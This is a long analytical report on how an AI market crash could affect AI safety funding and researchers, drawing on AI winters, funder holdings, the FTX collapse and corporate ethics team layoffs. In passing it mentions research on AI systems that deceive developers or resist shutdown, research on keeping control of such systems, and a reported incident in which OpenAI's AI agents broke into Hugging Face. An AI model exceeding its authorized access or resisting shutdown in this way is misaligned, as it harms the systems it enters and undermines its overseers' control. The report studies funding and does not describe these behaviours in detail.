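McDermott's prediction that projects would be renamed came true. Senator recalls that research proposals avoided the term AI and used "machine intelligence", "decision support" or "optimization" instead. Companies that sold rule-based software in the 1990s called it business logic, and other developers built similar rules into network security. Some groups had never used the label. IBM, for example, did not think of its speech recognition work as AI, though its researchers made great progress from the 1970s onward by training statistical models on huge amounts of text.

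Renaming can make the loss of AI research look larger or smaller than it was. A count of grants with "artificial intelligence" in the title would overstate the loss, just as newspaper coverage of AI fell further than the work did. Treating everything later called machine learning as old AI under a new name would understate it. Much of machine learning used probability and data where expert systems had used hand-written rules, and many of its researchers came from statistics or engineering. Research on expert systems mostly ended, though the software became an ordinary part of corporate computing.

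Work done under a new name can also become a separate field. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee. Few were interested, because they had their own conferences and no longer needed his.

### How neural network research survived

Neural networks are a famous case of research that outlived its funding. A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, so nobody has to write rules for it. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt used US military funding to build the Perceptron, a neural network that recognized simple images. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with one layer of adjustable connections could recognize only a limited range of patterns. By the 1980s neural networks had nearly disappeared from AI textbooks, and Elaine Rich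 dismissed them in two sentences in her 1983 textbook.

Rivals within AI had turned its laboratories away from neural networks years before the winter of the late 1980s, but they had less influence over other fields. Engineers continued to study networks for pattern recognition. Psychologists used them to model memory and perception, and did not need the approval of the AI laboratories. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival, had trained in both psychology and AI, and was a doctoral student at Edinburgh when the Lighthill report appeared. In 1986 he, the psychologist David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published an influential account of how to train networks with several layers.

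The second winter may even have helped neural network research. As researchers lost faith in hand-written rules, they became more willing to consider alternatives. Neural network specialists started their own annual conference in 1987. Hinton was hardly an outcast, since he joined AAAI's council in 1988. Industry paid for some of the work. Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 the technology was in machines that processed bank cheques. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were among the technology's creators.

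Interest in neural networks faded again in the late 1990s. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton directed it for about a decade, and its members included LeCun and Bengio. The programme cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, most of which went on workshops and summer schools, with modest support for the members' own research. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image recognition contest and won by a wide margin, which started the present boom.

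Neural network research would almost certainly have survived without the CIFAR programme, so the sequence of events only partly supports the claim that a tiny grant saved the technology behind modern AI. By 2004 Hinton already had a professorship in Toronto, LeCun in New York and Bengio in Montreal, and their universities would have kept paying their salaries. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, which did not belong to the programme, also kept working on neural networks and won contests. AlexNet needed cheap graphics chips and a very large collection of labelled images, neither of which CIFAR provided.

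CIFAR's programme, which began in 2004, may still have brought the revival of neural networks forward. Researchers whose papers other computer scientists kept rejecting met regularly with people who took the work seriously, and their students met each other. Within about two years, members' groups published important papers on training deep networks. CIFAR had also made Hinton a fellow when he moved to Toronto in 1987, during the expert systems bust. He left the United States partly because he objected to computer scientists working on missile defence, so Canadian funding mattered for reasons unrelated to the winter. It is impossible to know whether the revival would have come as soon without the meetings, but CIFAR's money was probably useful because other institutions were already paying for the expensive part of the research.

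Neural networks are also a biased example, since people study the survival of neural network research only because it later succeeded. Artificial life, which simulated evolving populations of programs, attracted similar enthusiasm in the early 1990s and also had a small institutional home, at the Santa Fe Institute. The field later faded, and hardly anyone studies how its researchers supported themselves.

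### What carries over to AI safety research

Haigh says early AI was so vulnerable partly because it was concentrated in a few well-connected laboratories with few sponsors. AI safety research has the same weakness. It also has far fewer of the permanent university posts, funded partly through student demand for courses, that protected AI in the 1970s and 1990s. If safety research followed the pattern of the late 1980s, well-known researchers would mostly keep working, but newcomers would find no openings. The damage might not show until the established researchers retired or changed fields.

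The history of ALPAC suggests that the question a review panel chooses can matter more than the evidence it hears. Its members looked for a practical need and wrote that there was "no emergency in the field of translation". A government reviewing its AI safety spending in a quiet year could ask only whether AI was currently causing a catastrophe, and find that it was not. Safety researchers would fare better if the panel also asked whether their work could be done quickly once an emergency had begun.

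Researchers could rename some safety work as easily as others renamed expert systems. Work on making AI agents follow instructions, for example, could continue as quality control or security. Studies of how an AI system might deceive its developers or resist being shut down would be harder to relabel because they have fewer commercial uses. These studies may also require access to the newest models to find out what they would do under pressure, whereas neural network researchers could test their ideas for years on handwritten digits with ordinary computers.

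During the AI winters, sponsors cut funding for machine translation and expert systems after researchers had promised products and delivered poor ones, so the cuts were at least partly a response to evidence about the research. In contrast, a fall in AI share prices would not be evidence about whether alignment research works. Donors might cut funding for alignment research anyway, but the history of expert systems does not show that they would.

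The winters also don't show what happens to people whose job is to study the dangers of AI, because there were hardly any such jobs. Mitch Waldrop, a journalist at Science who sat on the 1984 panel, told AI researchers that the public's fears were as strong as its hopes and had some basis. He asked them to think about the human effects of their work alongside their ordinary research, as physicists thought about arms control. During the first winter, Joseph Weizenbaum could publish a book against handing human decisions to computers because MIT employed him as a computer scientist. In 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni could write about agents that avoid harm because they were professors with other work. None of them needed a sponsor who believed in the danger, but many of the roughly 1,100 people who now work full time on AI safety do.

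## How far safety funding depends on the value of AI companies

Most private money for AI safety research comes through one funder, Coefficient Giving. It recommends grants mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Several other large donors own or once bought shares in AI companies. The effect of a crash on the field therefore depends heavily on what a few people own and how they decide what to give each year.

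### How much money there is

Nobody publishes a complete yearly total of AI safety funding, and the longest series covers only Coefficient Giving. In the table below, the figures up to 2021 come from *A genealogy of AI safety*, and those for 2024 onward come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | Millions of dollars | What the figure covers |
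|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | Technical safety |
| 2016 | 6.6 | Technical safety |
| 2017 | 43.2 | Technical safety |
| 2021 | 81.7 | Technical safety |
| 2023 | about 46 | AI safety |
| 2024 | 168 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | 351 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2026 | over 1,000 (expected) | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |

Fieldbuilding means training, recruitment and similar support. Because the definitions change, the jump from 2023 to 2024 is probably smaller than it looks. Single large grants also distort the totals for some years. In 2017, $30 million of the total went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

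Estimates of Coefficient's AI funding differ even for a single year. For 2025, the public database of its main AI fund lists $324 million, while the organization says it committed $351 million. Manifund gets $409 million by adding a second fund, which covers catastrophic risks more generally. But funding has grown by much more than these differences. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

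Manifund also estimates what other funders give:

| Funder | 2025 (millions) | Expected in 2026 (millions) | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 | $1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 | $200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30 | $100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 | $64 | 3% |
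| Seven smaller funders | $32 | $138 | 7% |
| Total | $566 | $1,852 | |

The totals are rough because some money appears in two rows and several of the 2026 figures are targets. Coefficient's share of them is 72 percent in 2025 and 54 percent in 2026. The field depends on Moskovitz more than the 2026 share suggests, because he is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who used to finance that fund alone, is paying the other $34 million.

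Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, has mapped $2.9 billion of funding and traces about 71 percent of it to Coefficient. Her total combines past grants with projections, so it does not measure what the field has received. *Announcing Trace*, which introduces Manifund's funding database, reports a similar $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants since 2003, though some of its amounts are also estimates. Weiss-Blatt had earlier attributed more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser, used her research to argue that these donors had manufactured public distrust of AI.

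Governments' share of safety funding is harder to estimate, but they probably still give less than private donors. *A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It lists $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, and smaller sums from Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation. But the comparison uses only grants that the author could itemize. These came to about $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, which is less than Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone.

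Recent private grants have been very large for the field. In July 2026 Coefficient announced $160 million, $108 million of it unconditional, for Resolution, a research organization. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) calls this Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever. Timaeus, one of the groups that merged into Resolution, had started three years earlier with $143,000. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their developers, is getting more than $70 million over two years. The most it received from the same funder in any year from 2021 to 2023 was $10.7 million.

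If a crash came in 2027, grants like these would delay its effects, because Coefficient has already promised much of the money. The grants would also make the eventual drop in funding steeper for organizations that had hired enough people to spend the money.

### What the donors own

Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune began with Facebook shares, and Good Ventures still appears to hold some. Facebook's owner, Meta, spends heavily on AI, so those shares would probably fall in a crash, though its huge advertising business could limit the drop.

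Donors' links to Anthropic are more direct. Tallinn led the company's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz took part, as did the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. Funders backed mainly by these four investors account for nearly two thirds of the money that Manifund expects in 2026. Including the OpenAI Foundation brings the share to just over three quarters. The proportion that comes from AI shares may be lower, because the investors had other wealth and may have sold some of their holdings. Some donors keep AI shares so that they will have more to give if AI advances quickly, a strategy known as mission hedging.

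There is some evidence that Good Ventures gives more when its assets grow. GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health, reported that Coefficient had renewed its support at $175 million partly because Good Ventures had more assets available and wanted to spend them faster. In 2022, after technology shares fell, the same funder cut its planned support for GiveWell that year from $500 million to $350 million. Those grants were for global health, but the same fortune also funds AI safety.

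However, money has not always been what limits safety grants. In late 2025, Coefficient's technical safety team had only three people investigating grants, although it awarded more than $140 million that year. In a recruitment appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff explain that they need more colleagues to find projects nobody has proposed yet. If a funder has more money than its staff can assess projects for, a moderate loss of assets may not reduce its grants. But this protection is weakening as Coefficient's giving approaches $1 billion a year.

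Coefficient is also trying to rely less on Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, over twice as much as the year before, and that its total giving across all causes exceeded $1 billion. Whether these donors would make the funding steadier depends on where their money comes from, and many of the newest potential donors work at AI companies.

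### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the pledges were worth about $38 billion, counting only the founders' shares in the company. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November. Even allowing for new shares issued in between, the pledges must by then have been worth well over $100 billion. Other employees have promised shares that could add billions, and Anthropic has agreed to match those donations.

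Very little of this is available to safety researchers yet. After a listing, lockup agreements usually prevent insiders from selling shares for several months, often about six. Staff had an earlier chance to sell in a $6 billion sale organized by the company, but most of the wealth is still in shares. The pledges are also not legally binding and do not commit anyone to AI safety, so a founder could fulfill one by paying for malaria nets.

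If Anthropic's share price fell 80 percent, the pledges would lose most of their value but still be worth nearly as much as they were in February. Hardly any of this money has reached the field, so a crash in early 2027 would mainly eliminate grants that people were expecting. It could still harm research groups that had signed leases or hired staff because they expected the money.

### The OpenAI Foundation

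The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and few endowments depend so heavily on one company. At the $850 billion valuation investors gave OpenAI earlier in 2026, the stake was worth about $220 billion.

However, the foundation gives away so little of its wealth that a crash need not affect its grants. Manifund expects it to spend $250 million this year on what it calls AI resilience, or about a tenth of 1 percent of its stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI lost 80 percent of its value, the foundation would still own $44 billion of shares. Selling them would be the harder problem, since OpenAI is not publicly traded and there might be few willing buyers in a crash.

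It is also unclear how much of the foundation's money will go to safety research. Besides model safety, its AI resilience grants cover protection against biological threats and cyberattacks, and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million of these grants, but by November it had not published a list. It has no application process for safety researchers.

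### Forty billion dollars a year

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That would be more than twenty times Manifund's estimate of AI safety funding in 2026, but it covers giving to all causes. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, but so far only Anthropic has done so.

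Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, which includes the Berger interview, also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the two listings would create $370 billion of philanthropic assets. American private foundations have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be $18.5 billion on that sum. Giving $40 billion in a year would be more than twice the legal minimum. Donor-advised funds, which many technology employees use, have no minimum. Donors get the tax deduction when they put shares into the fund and can leave them there for years.

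*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) presents a model that narrows Ransohoff's figures in stages, estimating how much wealth donors can turn into cash, how fast they will give it away, and how much will go to AI safety. The share that goes to safety matters most and is the hardest to predict. Five percent of $40 billion would double the field's present funding, while 1 percent, or $400 million, would be less than half of what Coefficient gives now.

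### Company budgets and public money

AI companies pay for their safety teams out of revenue and money from investors. A rough estimate from around 2023, based on the number of safety staff and their likely pay, put the cost at $32 million a year for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller company. The cost must now be far higher, but the companies do not publish comparable budgets.

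AI companies vary in how exposed they are to a crash. Alphabet could pay Google DeepMind's researchers from advertising profits. Anthropic raised about $94 billion by selling shares in November, so it could keep its safety team for years even if it could not raise any more. OpenAI still needs new investment to cover its losses. Startups that sell safety tools or testing are more vulnerable. They have raised about $268 million of venture capital, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, and their investors expect a profit.

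A company can also cut its safety work during a boom, for reasons unrelated to its share price. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had left.

Government support depends more on politics than on the value of AI companies. In 2025, while AI companies were rapidly gaining value, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name. A crash would affect public budgets mainly by lowering tax revenue or convincing ministers that AI no longer mattered.

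Some public programmes do include private money. The backers of the British institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for outside researchers, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Nvidia has separately promised computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. In a crash, the companies might reconsider such gifts sooner than the government would close its institute.

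### A worked example

Suppose a field receives $100 million a year. Donors with 30 percent of their wealth in AI shares give $60 million, donors with all of their wealth in AI shares give $20 million, and governments give $20 million. AI shares then fall by 80 percent, about as far as the Nasdaq fell after 2000, and all other assets fall by 30 percent. Prices were steady before the crash and do not recover, and governments keep giving the same amount. These proportions are invented, but they loosely resemble the real ones.

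The mixed donors keep 20 percent of the value of their AI shares and 70 percent of everything else, which leaves them with

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55

of their former wealth. The other donors keep 0.2 of theirs.

If donors give a fixed share of their current assets, their grants fall immediately by the same proportions. Many endowments instead spend a share of their average value over three years. In the first year after the crash, that average still includes two years from before it, so the mixed donors' grants fall only to (1 + 1 + 0.55) / 3, or 85 percent of the old level. By the third year, the average no longer includes any years from before the crash.

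| Source (millions) | Before the crash | Share of current assets, years 1 and 3 | Three-year average, year 1 | Three-year average, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors with mixed wealth | $60 | $33 | $51 | $33 |
| Donors with only AI shares | $20 | $4 | $15 | $4 |
| Governments | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Total | $100 | $57 | $86 | $57 |

Averaging gives grantees two more years to adjust but does not change the final level of funding. One year after the same crash, funding would be down 14 percent with averaging and 43 percent without it.

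The result depends only partly on how much AI stock the mixed donors hold. If they held none, total funding would still fall to $66 million, because their other investments would also lose value. If AI shares made up 60 percent of their wealth, it would fall to $48 million. The uncertainty about what Moskovitz and Tuna own matters, but a general market crash would hurt safety funding either way.

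AI share prices have been volatile, which makes it more useful to base grants on an average of several years' value. Imagine that a donor's shares were worth $25 million, $50 million and $100 million in successive years, then fell to $20 million and stayed there. A donor who gives 10 percent of current value would cut grants from $10 million to $2 million. One who gives 10 percent of the three-year average would give $5.8 million at the peak and $5.7 million the year after. By the third year at the lower value, both would be giving $2 million. The second donor gives less in the boom, which is a drawback if that is when research matters most.

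The private donors in the example end up giving 46 percent of what they gave before. If Manifund's total for 2026 fell by the same proportion, about $860 million a year would remain, 50 percent more than in 2025. The field would have more money than it had two years before the crash, but organizations would have planned for twice as much.

Actual donors don't have to follow either rule. Moskovitz and Tuna intend to give away most of their fortune during their lifetimes, so they could keep their grants steady in a crash and run out of money sooner. They could also decide that AI safety was less urgent because AI shares had fallen.

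### The collapse of FTX

AI safety has already lost one major funder, the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX started in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund aimed to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes.

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, after customers discovered that it could not return their deposits. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some groups that had already received grants had to give them back, because the bankruptcy process can recover recent payments for creditors.

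*A genealogy of AI safety* names AI safety grants worth $18.7 million that FTX's fund made between February and August 2022, and cites an estimate of about $32 million for all of the fund's AI safety grants. That estimated total, given in about six months, is about 40 percent of the most Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had given to technical safety in any year up to then.

Redwood Research is an example of how far a single organization's funding can fall. In 2022 it received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.6 million from FTX. In 2023 it received $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy and nothing from FTX, less than a third of the 2022 total. Open Philanthropy did not replace the money FTX had given. Some of the earlier money may have been meant to last more than a year, in which case Redwood's spending would have fallen less than its funding.

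Open Philanthropy was in a weak position to replace the AI safety funding lost when FTX collapsed. Its assets had shrunk in the stock market fall of 2022, and it paused most new grants in this area for a time, then raised its standards for them. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024, across all its causes. Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving rose sharply in 2024, more than a year after the collapse.

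*Historical EA funding data* (2025) tracks grants linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good and that supplied much of AI safety's early funding. It first described a steady decline after the collapse of FTX, one of the field's largest donors, but further data changed some of its conclusions. Between 2022 and 2024, grants for reducing long-term risks, including those from AI, fell by 13 percent, while global health grants fell by 9 percent. The 13 percent decline was fairly mild given the loss of FTX's funding.

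The timing makes it hard to credit the field's resilience for the recovery in funding after FTX's bankruptcy. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, which grew into its safety institute. That October a group of AI companies announced a $10 million safety fund, and in December OpenAI promised another $10 million in grants. None of this directly replaced FTX's money, and an independent researcher who had lost an FTX grant could not necessarily get a job in the British government. But total funding recovered partly because AI had suddenly become famous, and without ChatGPT the gap might have lasted much longer.

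An AI crash would also differ from the FTX collapse because it could hit many donors at once. In 2022 a grantee could apply to funders whose wealth did not depend on cryptocurrency. If AI shares collapsed, Moskovitz, Tallinn, Macroscopic and Anthropic's staff could all lose money in the same month. But FTX was a fraud that left almost nothing for its grantees, while a donor whose shares fell by 80 percent would still have a fifth of their value. FTX had bought a $500 million stake in Anthropic, which the bankruptcy administrators sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, long before the listing. The money went to creditors.

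### Whether AI money makes the field less critical

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding rises and falls with the value of the companies under scrutiny. Her example is Redwood, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate how the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood's main funder hopes to attract newly rich AI employees as donors. Stan's claim overstates the current dependence, since most of the money today originally came from Facebook, but it may become true if Anthropic's founders keep their pledges.

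The link between safety funding and the value of AI companies could affect what researchers publish as well as how many of them there are. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* looks at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. Its main funder, Tallinn, is also an observer on Anthropic's board, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating methods. SaferAI has issued three downgrades, so its ratings are evidently not always favorable. But the article argues that an institute testing a drug would have to disclose such ties whatever its results, and that no regulator requires such disclosure for AI.

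Money can influence a field without anyone trying to suppress reports or silence groups. Donors who work at Anthropic may sincerely prefer research that could make its models safer to campaigns that would stop it from building them. If thousands of them give accordingly, groups that want to halt AI development will grow more slowly than groups that test models. Comparing how fast the two kinds of group grow over the next five years could test this.

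The evidence so far is mixed on whether funders' stakes in AI companies discourage criticism of the industry. Tallinn has profited from Anthropic, yet his stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. He has also promised at least $5 million toward a prize for AI companies that let others inspect them for security risks. Sacks complains that AI safety donors fund too much criticism of the industry, which suggests that their money has not prevented it. But a funder can support criticism in general and still be reluctant to support criticism of a company it has a stake in.

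Some funders have set rules to reduce this conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that when it invests in an AI company for charitable reasons, it will normally donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This keeps its new investments from giving it a reason to go easy on those companies, but the rule does not cover shares its donors bought for themselves. Astralis goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, and it still expects to raise about $100 million this year.

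A crash could make researchers more cautious even if no donor asked them to be. A group with several possible funders can publish a report that one of them dislikes and still seek money from the others. If only one still had money to give, the group would have much more reason to avoid offending that one.

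## Whether safety researchers would stay

A crash that halved safety funding would not necessarily halve the number of safety researchers. Some would stay by taking a pay cut or finding another employer, and others might leave even if their own grants were secure. Nobody has observed safety researchers during a long slump, so most of the evidence comes from people in similar positions.

### How many people there are

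The estimate of about 1,100 full-time workers dates from September 2025. It was made by using an AI tool to find organizations, then visiting their websites to estimate how many people at each one worked on safety. It counted roughly 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. Some errors make the total too high and others make it too low. The list includes one nonprofit, Apart Research, twice. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that it had about 18 technical staff, not 10, while someone at a Cambridge center listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

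By a rough count, 90 people on the technical list worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, 130 in university groups, and 50 at Britain's AI Security Institute. Most of the other 350 were at nonprofits and start-ups, which need donors or investors.

The field looks larger if one counts papers instead of jobs. AI safety papers made up 8.3 percent of those accepted at leading machine learning conferences in 2026, up from 0.3 percent in 2019. An AI model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the category's boundary is fuzzy. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available text, only about 150 had a link to a known safety organization or funder. The people who wrote the rest probably have university or company jobs that would survive the loss of safety donors, though they could also change subject easily. They tend to concentrate on certain subjects. Since 2019 these conferences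 have accepted 657 safety papers on interpretability but only 9 on control, which Redwood Research studies. Subjects like control depend much more on the small dedicated workforce.

### What became of trainees

Most technical researchers now enter the field through short fellowships. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish one in 2026, about twice the field's entire full-time workforce in 2025. According to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), MATS, the largest program, pays $1,250 a week for 12 weeks, and some fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months. Its new residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for up to two years, but takes at most 30 people annually.

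By MATS's own count, about 80 percent of its 446 past fellows work in AI safety or security, and around 10 percent have co-founded an organization. MATS also surveyed graduates in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, but it warns that successful graduates were more likely to answer. The results by cohort show 83 to 100 percent of respondents working at AI safety organizations, while the written summary gives a figure of 50 to 80 percent or more. In an earlier survey of graduates, 49 percent had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, usually on a grant.

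All of these figures come from years when safety jobs were multiplying. They show that graduates wanted to stay and could find work, but not how long they would keep looking if there were no safety jobs.

### What a funding gap does to researchers

The best general evidence comes from American biomedical research. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied the R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health. An R01 usually runs for four or five years, after which the laboratory must apply to renew it. The study covers only renewed grants. In about a fifth of cases, the new money came more than 30 days late, sometimes because Congress was slow to pass a budget. Half of these gaps lasted less than three months.

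Tham and colleagues used payment records from research universities to identify who had worked in each laboratory, and tax and census records to find out what happened to them afterward. They compared people in laboratories that had a funding gap with people in laboratories whose money arrived on time, before and after the old grant expired. This separates the effect of the gap from ordinary academic turnover. The table gives the average effects over the following five years for laboratories with only one R01.

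| Group | Chance of having no job in the United States | Earnings of those who kept working there |
|---|---|---|
| Students and postdocs | up 6.1 percentage points | down 20% |
| Other staff, such as technicians | up 2.6 points | down 34% |
| Faculty | no clear change | no clear change |
| Everyone | up 3.0 points | down 20% |

Among people whose funding continued, the share without an American job rose by about 8 points over the same period, so a funding gap increased departures from American jobs by nearly 40 percent. About half of the extra people without American jobs had left the country, and most published less than before. In laboratories with more than one R01, a funding gap had no effect on employment.

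A funding gap pushed about 6 more in every 100 students and postdocs out of the American workforce, a small effect in absolute terms. One laboratory head told the researchers about a technician who had already taken another job by the time the money arrived. Gaps of more than 90 days had no greater effect than shorter ones, which suggests that people decide early, while they still don't know whether the grant will come. All of these laboratories eventually got their money, but safety donors who had lost most of their wealth might never renew their grants, so the losses among safety researchers should be larger.

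The result for laboratories with several grants is less reassuring for AI safety groups, because all of a group's grants may come from one donor.

### Better outside pay and fewer permanent jobs

The biomedical workers who lost their positions did not move into industry in larger numbers, and they ended up earning less. Many safety researchers, by contrast, could earn much more by leaving. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the average stipend of a computer science doctoral student at about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. This pay gap makes quitting easier, though someone who joins a company's safety team has not left the field.

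Tham and colleagues think the funding gaps didn't harm faculty because they had long-term contracts and salaries from their universities. Few safety researchers have either. Even in university groups, many of the 130 or so safety researchers are students.

People's stated plans depend on what they think has crashed. *How are you preparing for the possibility of an AI bust?*, a question on an online forum, asked people in AI how they were planning for something like the dot-com crash. One respondent hoped to live on savings and keep working if powerful AI still seemed close. Another said they would be relieved, take a normal job and do alignment research as a hobby. A third reader pointed out that this second answer missed the point, because the discussion had turned to AI companies failing while the danger remained. The first answer fits a valuation crash and the second fits a capability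 stall, though a few forum replies are weak evidence about the field.

### The company teams of 2022 and 2023

Company researchers draw salaries instead of grants, but a company can close a team very quickly. The closest precedent is what happened to AI ethics and responsible-AI groups, which mostly worked on problems such as bias and misuse, not on catastrophe. *‘It’s an especially bad time’* (Duffy) traces many of these jobs to scrutiny of technology companies after the 2016 American election. Technology shares fell in 2022, and *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reports that the industry had laid off more than 300,000 people by March 2023.

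In September 2022, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of around two dozen people. A company representative said most of them would get other roles (Fortune, 2022). Twitter began its mass layoffs that November with its ethical AI team, according to former team members and Gizmodo. The team had 17 people before the cuts and one after them, according to AdExchanger (2023).

The Microsoft case is the best documented, thanks to a leaked recording. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the company's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 cut the team to seven, and most of the others moved elsewhere in Microsoft. In March 2023 the company told the remaining members on a video call that it was eliminating the team.

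Cost savings do not explain these layoffs well. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* reports that dozens of ethics staff were affected, at companies that were cutting tens of thousands of jobs. The seven salaries Microsoft saved were negligible next to the $11 billion it had invested in OpenAI. The companies also did not spread the cuts evenly. Twitter dismissed about half of its employees but 16 of the 17 people on its ethics team.

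On the recording, a Microsoft vice president said the reason was "very very high" pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers fast. The team had been working on the risks of those same products and had proposed, for example, that an image generator refuse prompts naming living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without this restriction, but Microsoft said it had made changes in response to the team's concerns. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), which draws on 25 interviews with ethics workers, found that companies rewarded frequent new products, whereas the results of ethics work were hard to prove or quantify. An ethics team therefore has little to show when managers are choosing what to cut.

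The companies say they moved the work closer to the engineers. This is at least partly true. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and told Fortune that hundreds of its employees worked on AI ethics. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University told TechTarget that such a move could make sense, but that a team might also not have contributed enough revenue. When Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, most members went to the group building generative AI (Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023)). People can keep their jobs in a reorganization like this even if their line of research ends.

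Low priority therefore explains the cuts better than cost does, although the layoffs gave managers an opportunity to make them. That low priority came partly from the start of the AI boom, when Microsoft was rushing to sell a technology that had just become exciting. A slump would ease that rush but give managers a new reason to ask what each team earns.

### How a movement survives without support

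A field that loses most of its people may still keep a core. Sociologists say a movement is in abeyance when a small committed group keeps it alive through hostile or indifferent years. In *Abeyance structure*, Johsua credits Verta Taylor with bringing this idea to the study of movements in a 1989 article about American feminism.

Many campaigners returned to private life after American women won the vote in 1920, but the National Woman's Party kept going. From 1945 to the 1960s, when the press mocked feminists and few politicians would listen to them, its members continued to lobby for an Equal Rights Amendment to the Constitution. According to Taylor, the party survived because its members had committed themselves to the cause for decades, and many had enough money or free time to work unpaid. The party also admitted members selectively, and its founder, Alice Paul, kept control of strategy.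 Members also had close friendships and a house in Washington where some of them lived, so activism was a large part of their social lives.

When feminism revived, these women had contacts, experience of lobbying and a goal that others could take up. Some of them joined the new organizations of the 1960s. But the features that held the party together also kept it small. Its members were mostly white, well-off and growing old, and it attracted few young, working-class or Black women. It also lost touch with other causes, because it judged nearly everything by whether it helped the amendment.

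### The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is AI safety's own example of a small core. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it as the Singularity Institute in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. He first meant to build a superintelligent AI, but within a few years he became convinced that such a system would be dangerous by default. In the early years he was the institute's only full-time researcher. By 2014 it was spending roughly $1 million a year and had about three full-time research fellows. That budget is less than a thousandth of what private funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

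Like Taylor's party, the institute had a dominant founder, a few loyal donors and a community with its own website, meetings and reading list. Transformer reports that many of today's prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field.

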